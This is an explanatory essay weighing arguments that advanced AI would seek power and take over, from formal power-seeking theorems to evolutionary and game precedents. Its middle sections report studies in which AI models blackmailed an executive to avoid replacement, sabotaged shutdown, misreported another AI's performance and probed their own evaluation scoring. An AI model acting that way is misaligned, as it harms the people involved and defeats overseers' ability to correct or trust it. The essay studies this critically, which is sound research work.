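In the formula, s is the agent's current state and R(s) is the reward for being in it. V*(s, γ) is the total reward the agent would collect from s onward by following the best possible plan, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. E is the average over possible goals. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent cannot change where it starts, and the fraction at the front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, being switched off has a power of 1/2, because the agent gets only that state's reward, which averages 1/2. Standing in the corridor has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers.

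The theorem doesn't depend on that way of choosing rewards. For any goal, we can shuffle which states get which rewards, as in the table. If the options that follow one action include a relabelled copy of the options that follow another, at least as many shuffles favour the first action as favour the second. Turner and colleagues apply a related result to the video game Pac-Man. Most reward functions, including ones unrelated to the game's score, favour keeping Pac-Man away from the ghosts, because only one future is possible once he dies.

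The proof assumes a finite number of states and an agent that follows the best possible plan. The shutdown result also assumes that the agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited future. A robot that cared only about its next state would have no reason to prefer the corridor to being off. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to choose good rewards rather than shuffle them at random. They present the most alarming step, from keeping options open to taking resources from others, as a conjecture.

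### From useful to catastrophic

The result depends on how someone divides the world into states. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) replaces the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which an agent can enter but never leave. If the left door led to ten Dreamland states and the other door still led to two rooms, the left door would be better for ten goals in twelve. The theorem would then predict that most agents shut themselves away, so AI would be easy to make harmless. More plausibly, an intelligent agent would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same. In that case, the number of states is a poor guide to behaviour, and the original prediction about shutdown loses its support too.

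Thorstad also separates three claims that writers often merge: that power would be useful to most agents, that most agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The first claim therefore doesn't establish the third. He also objects to the shuffling. Someone who helps an old lady across the road could in theory have had the opposite values and robbed her, but that doesn't mean they nearly became a robber, because upbringing shapes people's values, just as training shapes a machine's.

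Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, tested Bostrom's list of instrumental goals by asking what an agent with randomly chosen desires would do. He found that it would tend to leave less to chance, preserve its desires and keep more choices for later, but he found no such tendency towards the other goals on the list, such as acquiring resources. Even the preference for more choices may not threaten people. Thorstad reports Gallow's argument that disempowering humans could close off options by leaving fewer agents to deal with. The finding about preserving desires supports Bostrom, although Helena Ward and Jen Semler's *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals.

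The best defence of the formal argument is the philosopher Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). He compares the outcomes an agent could bring about in different situations, and how reliably it could do so. A destroyed agent has no choice about what happens next. An agent that survives could get roughly the same result by doing nothing, and it has other options as well. If surviving has no drawbacks, it is at least as good as being destroyed for every goal, and better for some. An agent with a random goal is therefore more likely than not to choose survival. Depending on its goal, it may also accept some risk to stay alive.

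Tarsney proved that this reasoning often gives no answer. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and an agent has two options. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise any one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that dislikes only one outcome and is content with the rest should take the first option, which is certain to satisfy it, because the second would satisfy it with probability 5/6. An agent that cares about only one outcome should take the second, which makes that outcome's probability 1/2 instead of 1/3. Neither option gives more power in a sense that lets us predict what an agent will choose when we don't know its goal.

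The uncertainty largely disappears when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, because an agent that can bring about almost any outcome can satisfy almost any goal. Tarsney concludes that the argument has the most predictive value for a system that could realistically take over, and little for one that has many powerful rivals. The prediction is therefore strongest for machines that already have most of the advantage they would need. He also notes that an agent can gain power without taking it from others. For example, if everyone in a group of friends would accept any other member's choice of pizza toppings, each of them has complete power over the toppings.

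Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne likewise point out that states seek power without destroying all their competitors, perhaps because they value foreigners' welfare at least a little. This is more reassuring about extinction than about loss of control, since states have often ruled foreigners whose welfare they valued a little.

### Whether intelligence brings a wish to dominate

LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador rejected the whole argument in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). Like Boudry, they traced the drive to dominate to evolution, which favoured our ancestors for seeking status, and they saw no need to build it into a machine. They argued that people confuse this drive with intelligence because humans have both. The psychologist Steven Pinker similarly argued in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that intelligence is the ability to find means to an end and does not determine what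 the end is.

Pinker's point is close to the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom uses to reach the opposite conclusion. If intelligence doesn't determine goals, an intelligent machine might have no desire to dominate people and no concern for them either. Bostrom also warned against assuming that machines have human passions. LeCun's and Pinker's objections are therefore more effective against the idea, familiar from films, of a machine that wants to dominate than against Bostrom's argument.

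In an online debate, Russell answered LeCun with the example of a robot rewarded only for fetching coffee. If someone might switch the robot off on the way, and it can prevent this, its best plan for getting the coffee includes doing so. LeCun replied that designers would give the robot other objectives and safeguards, and would correct its behaviour when it went wrong.

If a delivered coffee is worth 1 to the robot, and there is a 5 per cent chance that someone will switch the robot off before it delivers the coffee, disabling the switch gains it an expected 0.05. If its training also attaches a penalty of more than 0.05 to interfering with the switch, it will leave the switch alone. LeCun expects engineers to find such penalties easily. Russell worries that a far more capable system would have more to gain from interfering, and that its designers might get the penalty wrong.

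Punishing bad behaviour in training could also backfire. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* warns that power-seeking often produces results that people reward. If people punish only the power-seeking they notice, they may teach a system to hide it.

Boudry goes further than LeCun and questions whether AI systems have goals in the relevant sense. He distinguishes the drives of evolved creatures, which persist in every situation and serve a self that tries to stay alive, from the narrow targets that programmers give machines. A language model that nobody prompts does nothing. Boudry approvingly cites Séb Krier of Google, who criticised the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for assuming that advanced AI must be a unified agent with its own drives. The group replied that staff at AI companies talk about models' motivations because this helps predict what the models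 will do. Boudry thinks this reply misses Krier's point, since a description of behaviour can be convenient even if the system lacks one coherent set of goals.

Boudry's distinction counts against the idea that machines will crave power for its own sake. It is a weaker objection to instrumental convergence, which requires only that a system keep the same goal long enough for survival or resources to help. One of his readers observed that AI agents already pursue goals for about an hour at a time and that this period is growing. An agent with a month-long project might benefit from continuing to run, even if its owner set the goal, while a chatbot that answers one question and stops would not.

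### Heylighen on machines that work for others

Francis Heylighen, who studies complex systems at the Free University of Brussels, makes a more fundamental objection in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026). He traces values to living things' constant need to rebuild themselves. An animal that stops finding water dies, so natural selection gave animals a drive to find it. A language model produces text for other people and does nothing to maintain itself. If the power failed, it would stop, and data centre staff would have to restore the supply.

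This explains why a model has no built-in reason to survive, but it leaves the instrumental reason untouched, as Boudry's distinction did. Heylighen therefore attacks the orthogonality thesis as well. He relies on the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which of countless facts and consequences matter to a decision. A chess player with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns faces

30⁶⁰ ≈ 4 × 10⁸⁸

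possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. The real world offers far more possibilities than chess. Living things cope because their values direct their attention to what matters, and language models cope because they learned human values along with human knowledge from the same texts. A machine with a single goal would lack this guidance. If it tried to remove every obstacle to making paperclips, it would have to consider termites, rust, sunspots and an endless list of other things, so it could never carry out the plan that Bostrom fears.

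Chess fits Heylighen's argument poorly. Programs cannot examine 10⁸⁸ sequences either, yet they beat every human player with winning as their only goal. They use learned judgements to choose a small number of promising moves to search. The frame problem rules out perfect planning, but a machine could do a great deal of harm with imperfect plans, as people do. It could also know what is relevant to its goal without caring about everyone its plan affects, just as a burglar needs to know that people are asleep in a house but may not care about them.

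Heylighen's account of language models is more persuasive. A model trained on text containing millions of ordinary human judgements is unlikely to propose feeding people into a paperclip factory, which distinguishes it from the hypothetical machines of 2012. But that text also contains plenty of crime fiction, and developers don't stop training a model once it has learned to predict text. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* cites a 2023 experiment with text-based games, in which the models that researchers had trained further to maximise the game's score took the most power-seeking actions.

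Heylighen concedes that a helpful model might take unethical steps towards a harmless goal, such as trying to save its user's job by searching for material to blackmail the boss. He expects developers to prevent such obvious wrongdoing with guardrails, meaning training and rules that make a model refuse.

### What happened when models faced replacement

Anthropic researchers had already tested 16 models from several companies in a similar situation for *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). They gave each model access to the email of a fictional firm, where it could learn that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and that he was having an affair. In the best-known version, the model's instructions also gave it a goal that conflicted with the firm's new plans. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and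 DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent.

When the researchers removed both the planned replacement and the conflict of goals, blackmail almost disappeared, so discovering the affair was not enough to cause it. Some models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical and then did it anyway. Thorstad had asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and took its refusal as a sign that language models understand human aims too well to pursue a goal at all costs. The blackmail results weaken that evidence, because they show that a model can give the right answer to a question about ethics and still act differently when it has a task to complete.

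Palisade Research, a non-profit group in California, tested whether AI models resist being switched off. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish asked models to solve simple maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer would soon shut down. In an early version of the experiment, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged it in 7 of 100. Across the study, some models interfered in as many as 97 per cent of runs under certain instructions, while others almost always complied.

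### Motives or role-play

Neither experiment shows by itself why the models acted as they did. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thought the models in Palisade's test had received conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown that would prevent them from finishing. When the researchers stated clearly that the shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped resisting. This suggests that those models were trying to complete a task rather than stay alive.

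That reading is compatible with instrumental convergence, which predicts that a system will avoid shutdown for the sake of its task, but it suggests that a clear instruction can outweigh the incentive. Palisade's team replied by testing more models and differently worded instructions, and some resistance remained. They also found that models resisted more when the wording suggested that a shutdown would be permanent. An agent concerned only with finishing its maths would have no obvious reason to care whether the shutdown was permanent.

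Some critics think the models were acting out a story, which is also how Boudry explains deceptive text. When an AI in a story discovers both a plan to replace it and a compromising secret, blackmail is the obvious next step. Anthropic's researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to protect their goals. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compared such research with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language, in which researchers often read too much into striking anecdotes. They asked for clearer hypotheses, better control conditions and less use of words such as "scheming".

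Some of the 2026 evidence supports the role-play explanation. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) found that models sometimes misreported another AI system's performance or tampered with its shutdown, although nobody had told them to protect it. Protecting the other system did not help with their assigned task, so instrumental convergence explains this behaviour poorly. Role-play explains it better, because human writing contains many characters who protect their companions. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Anthropic similarly attributed its blackmail results mainly to internet text that portrays AI as evil and intent on survival. It reported that training models on the reasons for good conduct and on stories about well-behaved AI systems helped to remove the behaviour, and that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had blackmailed anyone in this test.

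The behaviour can be dangerous even if the model is only playing a role. A model that reveals an executive's secret does the executive the same harm when it is imitating a character. Some cases also don't look like imitation. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the testing organisation METR judged that the agents' main aim was to find out how their own evaluation was scored, which is closer to what Omohundro predicted than to a story about survival.

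Why models resist replacement matters most for predicting what more capable systems will do. If they resist because they have read about machines that do, better training texts should reduce the problem. If they resist because staying in operation helps them finish their work, the incentive will grow as people give them longer tasks, and developers will have to counteract it each time. Anthropic's later results favour the first, more hopeful explanation, unless the newer models have become better at recognising the test. In the original experiment, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55 per cent of runs where it said the situation was real, but in only 6.5 per cent of runs where it said it was being tested.

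## Whether the more intelligent competitor usually wins

Omohundro and Bostrom gave reasons why a capable machine might try to gain power. Whether it would succeed is a separate question, and Sutton assumed that the most intelligent party would. Moravec cited a precedent from biology in his book *Robot*, writing that "biological species almost never survive encounters with superior competitors." Joy (2000) quotes the passage at length in *Why the future doesn't need us*.

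Moravec's example is what happened to South America's marsupials after land rose at Panama and joined the continent to North America. He wrote that the northern placental mammals, which carry their young in the womb for longer than marsupials do, had slightly more effective metabolisms, reproduction and nervous systems. Within a few thousand years, he wrote, they had eliminated almost all the southern marsupials. He expected superior robots to do the same to humans in a completely free market, by competing for matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford them.

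### What happened to South America's mammals

Moravec was right that the northern mammals did better. About 45 per cent of the mammal genera (groups of closely related species) in South America today descend from northern immigrants, while only 10 per cent of those in North America, excluding Central America, descend from southern ones. But *Disproportionate extinction of South American mammals* (Carrillo, Faurby and colleagues, 2020) shows that the exchange took millions of years, roughly a thousand times longer than he supposed. It also was not a simple defeat of marsupials by placentals, because South America's native hoofed animals were placentals and all died out, while around 70 marsupial species still live in Central and South America, according to Animal Diversity Web.

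Carrillo and colleagues used nearly 20,000 fossils to find out why the exchange was so uneven. If northern mammals had been better colonists, they should have spread south faster than southern mammals spread north, or produced new genera faster once they arrived. The researchers found no significant difference in either. But native mammals died out faster in South America. Between 5.3 and 2.6 million years ago, the rate there was about 0.32 extinctions per genus per million years, against 0.18 in North America. That left fewer southern mammals to travel north.

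The immigrants could still have caused those extinctions. Carrillo and colleagues think native plant-eaters may have been easy prey for placental carnivores because they had not evolved alongside them. But the climate was also becoming cooler and drier, and a meteorite struck the Argentine Pampas about 3.3 million years ago, around the time more than a third of the region's genera disappeared. In *The puzzling history of South American mammals*, Carrillo calls the cause an open question.

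The native predators are a clearer test, because two species can compete for food only if they live at the same time and eat similar things. South America's main mammalian predators were the sparassodonts, relatives of the marsupials. Prevosti, Forasiepi and Zimicz (2011), in *The Evolution of the Cenozoic Terrestrial Mammalian Predator Guild in South America*, counted 11 species at their peak in the early Miocene, about 17 million years ago, and two by the time they died out about 3 million years ago. The first placental carnivores to arrive were small omnivores related to raccoons, but most sparassodonts ate almost nothing except meat. The last large sparassodont, the sabre-toothed *Thylacosmilus*, died out 1.2 to 2 million years before the appearance of the first large placental meat-eater, the sabre-toothed cat *Smilodon*.

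Gaps in the fossil record could hide an overlap. Prevosti and colleagues think this unlikely, because rocks from the intervening period contain foxes and weasels but no *Smilodon*. In *No evidence for niche competition*, Freitas-Oliveira, Lima-Ribeiro and Terribile (2024) compared the climates in which the sabre-tooths lived and concluded that *Thylacosmilus* probably never met either of two *Smilodon* species. They had only 28 fossils from the most relevant period, so their study adds modest support. They also note that sparassodont extinction rates had been high since 16 or 17 million years ago, long before any placental carnivore arrived.

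Australia would have been a better example for Moravec. It has lost more than a tenth of its native land mammal species since European settlement, and introduced cats and foxes were a major cause. But the cats and foxes ate animals that had no defence against them, so these losses are better evidence that unfamiliar predators are dangerous than that the more intelligent competitor usually wins.

### Neanderthals and mammoths

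Neanderthals are a closer comparison, because our own species replaced them. They disappeared about 40,000 years ago, a few thousand years after modern humans began to spread across Europe. Their brains were about as large as ours. In *Neandertal Demise* (2014), the archaeologists Paola Villa and Wil Roebroeks found that the archaeological record didn't support claims that Neanderthals had been worse than modern humans at hunting, making tools or using symbols.

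Neanderthals may have been vulnerable because there were so few of them. In 2019, Krist Vaesen and colleagues simulated Neanderthal populations without including any modern humans. They found that inbreeding, difficulty finding mates and random swings in births and deaths could together wipe out populations of up to 5,000 within 10,000 years. The simulation shows that Neanderthals could have died out even if they were as clever as modern humans, though it doesn't prove that modern humans played no part.

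An earlier encounter between modern humans and Neanderthals also counts against the idea that modern humans won simply because they were more intelligent. Modern humans were living in what is now Israel more than 100,000 years ago, but by about 60,000 years ago the people in the region's caves were Neanderthals. Modern humans eventually replaced the Neanderthals, but not completely, since most people outside Africa have inherited 1 to 2 per cent of their DNA from Neanderthals.

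The extinction of many large mammals is stronger evidence that humans are dangerous to other species. Between about 50,000 and 3,000 years ago, around half of all land mammal species heavier than 40 kilograms died out. Climate change probably contributed, but the losses on several continents followed the arrival of humans. They were worst in Australia and the Americas. Africa, where large animals had evolved alongside human ancestors, lost far fewer species.

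The hunters needn't have been especially skilful. In 2001 the palaeontologist John Alroy simulated the human settlement of North America and found that even slow human population growth and random hunting could wipe out slow-breeding animals. His best simulation correctly predicted whether 32 of 41 species would survive. People needed enough intelligence to make spears and hunt in groups, but they didn't need a plan to defeat the mammoths, or even to know that the mammoths were disappearing. This precedent is disturbing for a different reason from Moravec's. It suggests that a capable newcomer can cause extinctions without intending to and without competing for the same food.

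### Gorillas, cattle and krill

Gorillas share ancestors with humans and are much stronger, but their future depends on what humans decide. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell used their situation to introduce "the gorilla problem", the question of whether humans could keep their supremacy and autonomy beside more intelligent machines.

Russell's comparison of humanity's position with that of gorillas illustrates loss of control well. About 250 mountain gorillas remained in the Virunga mountains in the early 1980s. The world total passed 1,000 in 2018 because people had guarded the gorillas, treated their injuries and limited hunting. The gorillas caused neither the decline nor the recovery. But the comparison is limited, because gorillas did not design humans, train them or own what humans needed to live. Russell presents it as a problem for engineers to solve, not as a forecast.

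It is also unclear whether individual intelligence put humans in charge. People with brains like ours have existed for perhaps 300,000 years. For nearly all that time they were rare and posed little threat to gorillas beyond occasional hunting. Guns, logging and farming, which came long after such brains evolved, made humans a serious threat.

If success means abundance, intelligence matters even less. Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo estimated the mass of living things in *The biomass distribution on Earth* (2018):

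| Group | Billion tonnes of carbon |
|---|---|
| Plants | 450 |
| Bacteria | 70 |
| Fungi | 12 |
| All animals | 2 |
| Livestock | 0.1 |
| Humans | 0.06 |
| Antarctic krill (one species) | 0.05 |
| Wild mammals | 0.007 |

Humans make up about 0.01 per cent of the Earth's total biomass. The estimate for bacteria could be wrong by a factor of ten, but they would still outweigh humans more than a hundred times over. Human intelligence has not eliminated bacteria as rivals either. Tuberculosis, a bacterial disease that doctors know how to cure, still kills more than a million people a year.

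The same estimates show how much humans have changed the world. The mass of wild land mammals is about a seventh of what it was before the large ones died out, and the mass of plants has fallen by about half since civilisation began. Krill, which weigh nearly as much as humanity, have had no similar effect. Cattle are numerous because people find them useful, but they control almost nothing about their own lives. A species can thrive without intelligence, but none has ever deliberately decided what happens to the others without it.

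### Individual intelligence or shared knowledge

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that humans dominate because they learn from one another and build up knowledge over generations. One of his examples is the expedition of Robert Burke and William Wills, who became stranded in the Australian interior in 1861. They tried to live on nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people ate. Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1 unless it is prepared properly, and the explorers didn't know how to prepare it. Both men died, but their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

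Experiments with children and apes support the same conclusion. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues tested 105 two-year-old children, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children and the chimpanzees did about equally well on tasks involving space, quantity and cause. On social tasks, such as copying a solution or following someone's gaze, the children got about 74 per cent right and the apes about 35 per cent.

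People can improve technology that they don't understand. In a 2019 experiment by Maxime Derex and colleagues, each person in a chain tried to make a wheel roll faster down a track by moving weights on its spokes, then passed on their last designs. After five people, the wheels were considerably faster, but later participants understood no better than the first why the wheels worked.

Individual intelligence still matters in Henrich's explanation. A species needs considerable brainpower before it can accumulate culture at all; chimpanzees, for example, can't learn from books. Children also surpass chimpanzees at physical reasoning after age two, though they are learning from adults during that time. The evidence supports the view that individual intelligence made cumulative culture possible, and culture then produced most of humanity's power.

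A sufficiently clever machine might overpower humanity by itself if individual intelligence mattered most, because the important comparison would then be between one machine and one person. But if shared knowledge matters most, even a brilliant machine would struggle as Burke and Wills did when it faced a task that nobody had written instructions for. It would also be competing with everything that billions of people know and own, including their other machines.

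Machines can share knowledge far more easily than humans can, because every copy of a model has whatever the original learned in training. Models are also trained on much of what humans have written, so they inherit a culture that took thousands of years to build.

Copying a model spreads existing knowledge more easily than it creates new knowledge. In Henrich's account, large populations innovate faster partly because different people try different things and make different lucky mistakes. A million copies of one model would share its blind spots as well as its skills. Developers can make the copies differ by giving them different tasks, tools or training, but then they have to combine what the copies learn, which is harder than copying a file. People can also learn from machines, as chess players do, if they can understand the machines' output and the owners let them see it.

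### Ability and power among people

If intelligence reliably brought power, the most powerful people would also be the most intelligent. Sweden is a good place to check, because for decades nearly every young man there took a cognitive test before military service. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Ernesto Dal Bó, Frederico Finan and colleagues, 2017) combined the results with records of elected politicians. Politicians scored higher on average than the people they represented, and higher even than others from similar families.

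Chief executives also scored well above average. In *Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (2018), Renée Adams, Matti Keloharju and Samuli Knüpfer studied about a million Swedish men and found that the median head of a large company was in the top 17 per cent for cognitive ability. About one man in six therefore scored higher than the median head of a large company, but almost none of these men ran such a company. The median executive ranked higher, in the top 5 per cent, on a combination of cognitive ability, height and traits such as persistence and social maturity.

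Timothy Judge, Amy Colbert and Remus Ilies combined 151 samples in *Intelligence and Leadership* (2004), a meta-analysis that covered both who became a leader and how well leaders performed. The correlation was 0.27, after corrections for measurement error and for samples that contained too narrow a range of ability. A correlation r accounts for a share r² of the variation, here about 7 per cent. If both traits follow a normal distribution, the chance that the more intelligent of two randomly chosen people is also the better leader is

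1/2 + arcsin(0.27)/π ≈ 0.59

Intelligence predicts who leads only slightly better than chance. The correlation was stronger when researchers asked people how intelligent a leader seemed than when they used written tests, so a reputation for intelligence may help more than the ability itself.

A defender of the premise can fairly reply that people differ very little from one another in intelligence compared with the gap between people and gorillas, so we can't infer from a correlation among humans what a mind far outside the human range could do. The Swedish data still suggest that a machine would need more than intelligence to gain power by the same route as politicians and chief executives. Voters and boards choose people they trust, so the machine would need human supporters.

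### AI against expert persuaders

A machine might win those supporters by persuading them, and AI already does this better than experts in text conversations. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in rating with the change after an unrelated chat. They offered most groups of human persuaders prizes of up to £1,000, and the debaters helped choose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation.

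| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, a conversation with AI raised donations by about 21 pence, and a conversation with a professional canvasser raised them by about 7 pence.

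For the second experiment, the researchers let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and study what it would have said in their place. After this coaching, the AI still led by 4.1 points. The lead disappeared only when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person. Normally the AI sent 294 words in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when restricted.

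The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were poor at noticing false ones. AI therefore seems to have won by making more arguments, not by understanding its audience better. This supports the premise only if fast writing counts as intelligence, though speed can give a machine influence either way. A platform could remove the advantage by limiting the length and speed of messages.

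The advantage also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on political attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. Participants had volunteered for paid studies and talked to strangers by text, whereas politicians usually rely on loyalties built over years. A system that talked to the same people every day might have a more lasting effect, but these experiments did not test that.

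### Forecasting

Forecasting tournaments test judgement more directly, because talking faster gives no advantage. In the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench, people and language models estimate the probability of future events. Their Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, with the result counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 per cent gives a score of 0.25.

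In October 2025 the institute reported a score of 0.081 for superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions, and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. It projected that models would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. In the summer of 2025, a system from the British company Mantic came eighth in a public forecasting contest with more than 500 entrants. These results predate the strongest current models, so they probably understate what machines can do now.

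Even a clearly better forecaster might gain only a small practical advantage. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 70 per cent probability, another gives it 65 per cent, and 70 is correct. They would make the same decision in most situations, and in any single case the event may not happen. The better forecaster gains through many repeated decisions, such as thousands of trades, each of which depends slightly on the difference.

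### Skill against a head start

*AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent*, a forum post, bases its case on this accumulation of small advantages. It argues that machines need only be slightly and consistently better than people at making decisions to take control. It also defines intelligence as the ability to decide what happens despite opposition, which makes it true by definition that the more intelligent side wins. Its argument from competitive games has more substance. In the post's example, modelled on a team video game, every 1,500 rating points triple a player's odds of winning. The best player is eight of these steps above an average one, which gives odds of 3⁸, or 6,561, to 1.

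A small edge adds up in this way when both sides start level. Suppose a contest consists of 1,000 decisions worth one point each, and the machine has a 52 per cent chance of winning each one. It then has about an 89 per cent chance of winning the majority. If its opponents start 60 points ahead, its chance of finishing in front falls to about 25 per cent. But if the contest lasts for 10,000 decisions with the same head start, its chance rises to more than 99.9 per cent. A head start therefore protects the weaker side best when that side can end the contest early, for example by switching the machine off.

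Chess players can measure this trade-off, because the stronger side can start without one of its pieces. The usual rating formula gives the stronger player an expected score of

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

where D is the difference in ratings. A leading chess program is perhaps 900 points stronger than an ordinary grandmaster, so it should score more than 99 per cent. In 2020 the grandmaster David Smerdon played six games against the program Komodo, which started each one without a knight. Smerdon won the match 5–1. A score of one in six is what the formula predicts for a player 280 points weaker than the opponent, so the missing knight cost Komodo roughly 1,200 points. The estimate is rough, because six games are few and programs get their ratings mainly by playing each other.

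Handicaps smaller than a knight had not been enough. In 2016 Hikaru Nakamura, then one of the best players in the world, lost 2½–1½ to the chess program Komodo when it gave him advantages such as an extra pawn. Komodo assumed that its opponent would reply well, which is a poor strategy for a player who needs the opponent to make mistakes. Volunteers have since trained versions of another program, Leela Chess Zero, specifically to play without some of their pieces, and these have beaten grandmasters at fast chess even after giving up a knight. The size of the head start humans need evidently depends on how well the machine has learned to exploit human weaknesses.

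Humans can exploit machines' weaknesses too. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to find flaws in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo, although human amateurs could beat it. It let KataGo surround its stones and then encircled the surrounding group, a threat that KataGo failed to detect. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the method and beat a top program in 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play. Developers then trained KataGo against the attack, but researchers found new attacks.

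KataGo's defeats show that the better player doesn't always win. They are less encouraging as a model for humanity, because a computer needed millions of practice games against KataGo to find the weakness, and people might not get that many attempts against a machine in the real world.

### Where more intelligence gains little

Board games also exaggerate the value of intelligence, since the players see everything and can calculate the result of each move. Weather is different because it is chaotic, meaning that tiny differences grow until they change the outcome completely. If an error starts at size δ and doubles every d days, the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some size Δ. That takes

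T = d × log₂(Δ/δ)

days. With a doubling time of a day and a half, measuring the weather ten times more accurately adds only about five days of useful forecasts. Measuring it a hundred times more accurately adds about ten. In the real atmosphere the return is worse, because very small errors grow faster than large ones. Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated in 2019 that the limit for day-to-day weather in the middle latitudes is about two weeks, however good the model and the measurements.

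There may be similar limits on how far ahead anyone can predict wars, markets and elections, although nobody can calculate those limits as precisely. If so, a superintelligence planning a takeover could not work out every consequence years in advance, but it could still prepare for several outcomes and correct its course, as a good sailor can cross an ocean without knowing next month's winds. Unpredictability makes an elaborate plan less likely to work, but it does not particularly protect the less intelligent side.

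Slow experiments limit a clever researcher in another way. Lenski's bacteria took about 15 years to reach the generation in which they began to feed on citrate, and a better theory would not have made them divide faster. If thinking takes up a share p of a project and a machine does that part s times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1/((1 − p) + p/s)

If thinking takes 80 per cent of a project's time and waiting for experiments takes the rest, a machine that thinks a thousand times faster still needs about a fifth of the original time to finish.

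Intelligence can also reduce the waiting, by choosing better experiments or replacing them with calculations. For many proteins, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts in minutes a shape that would once have taken months of laboratory work to determine. But AlphaFold learned from structures that laboratories had spent decades determining, and in fields without such data, someone still has to collect it.

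Scarce materials and equipment cause a similar delay. An AI might design a much better computer chip in an afternoon, but making the most advanced chips requires lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Each of these machines contains parts from hundreds of suppliers and takes months to build. The AI would have to buy some, seize them or invent a substitute, which would also require factories to build.

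## Whether lacking emotions and a body is an advantage

Machines might outcompete people without being much more intelligent if emotions and biological bodies hold people back badly enough. The two call for different evidence, although the popular argument treats them as one handicap. The evidence on emotions includes experiments on people with damage to the brain areas involved in feeling, while assessing bodies mostly means comparing biological hardware with machine hardware.

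### Patients who invested better

Some of the best evidence that feelings distort choice comes from a betting game. In *Investment Behavior and the Negative Side of Emotion*, Shiv, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005) gave each participant $20 and 20 chances to invest a dollar. Whenever a participant invested, the experimenter tossed a coin. The participant lost the dollar on heads and received $2.50 on tails, so investing a dollar returned $1.25 on average. Someone who invested every time had about a 13 per cent chance of ending up with less than $20.

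Fifteen participants had damage to areas involved in emotion, such as the amygdala and the orbitofrontal cortex. Seven had damage elsewhere in the brain, and 19 had none.

| Group | Rounds in which they invested | Rounds after a loss in which they invested | Average final sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to emotional areas | 83.7% | 85.2% | $25.70 |
| Damage elsewhere | 60.7% | 37.1% | $20.07 |
| No damage | 57.6% | 40.5% | $22.80 |

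All three groups invested often at first, but people with normal emotions grew more cautious as the game went on, especially after losing. The final sums exaggerate how much this caution cost them. Someone who invested in every round could expect to finish with only $25, and the patients with emotional damage finished with more than that, so they must have had some luck with the coin. Based on how often each group invested, those patients should have finished about $1.30 ahead of the healthy participants, rather than the actual $2.90.

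The same caution can be expensive outside the laboratory. Most people refuse a bet with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $150. A trading program that felt no fear could take 100 such bets and, like anyone who did so, would have only about a 7 per cent chance of losing money overall.

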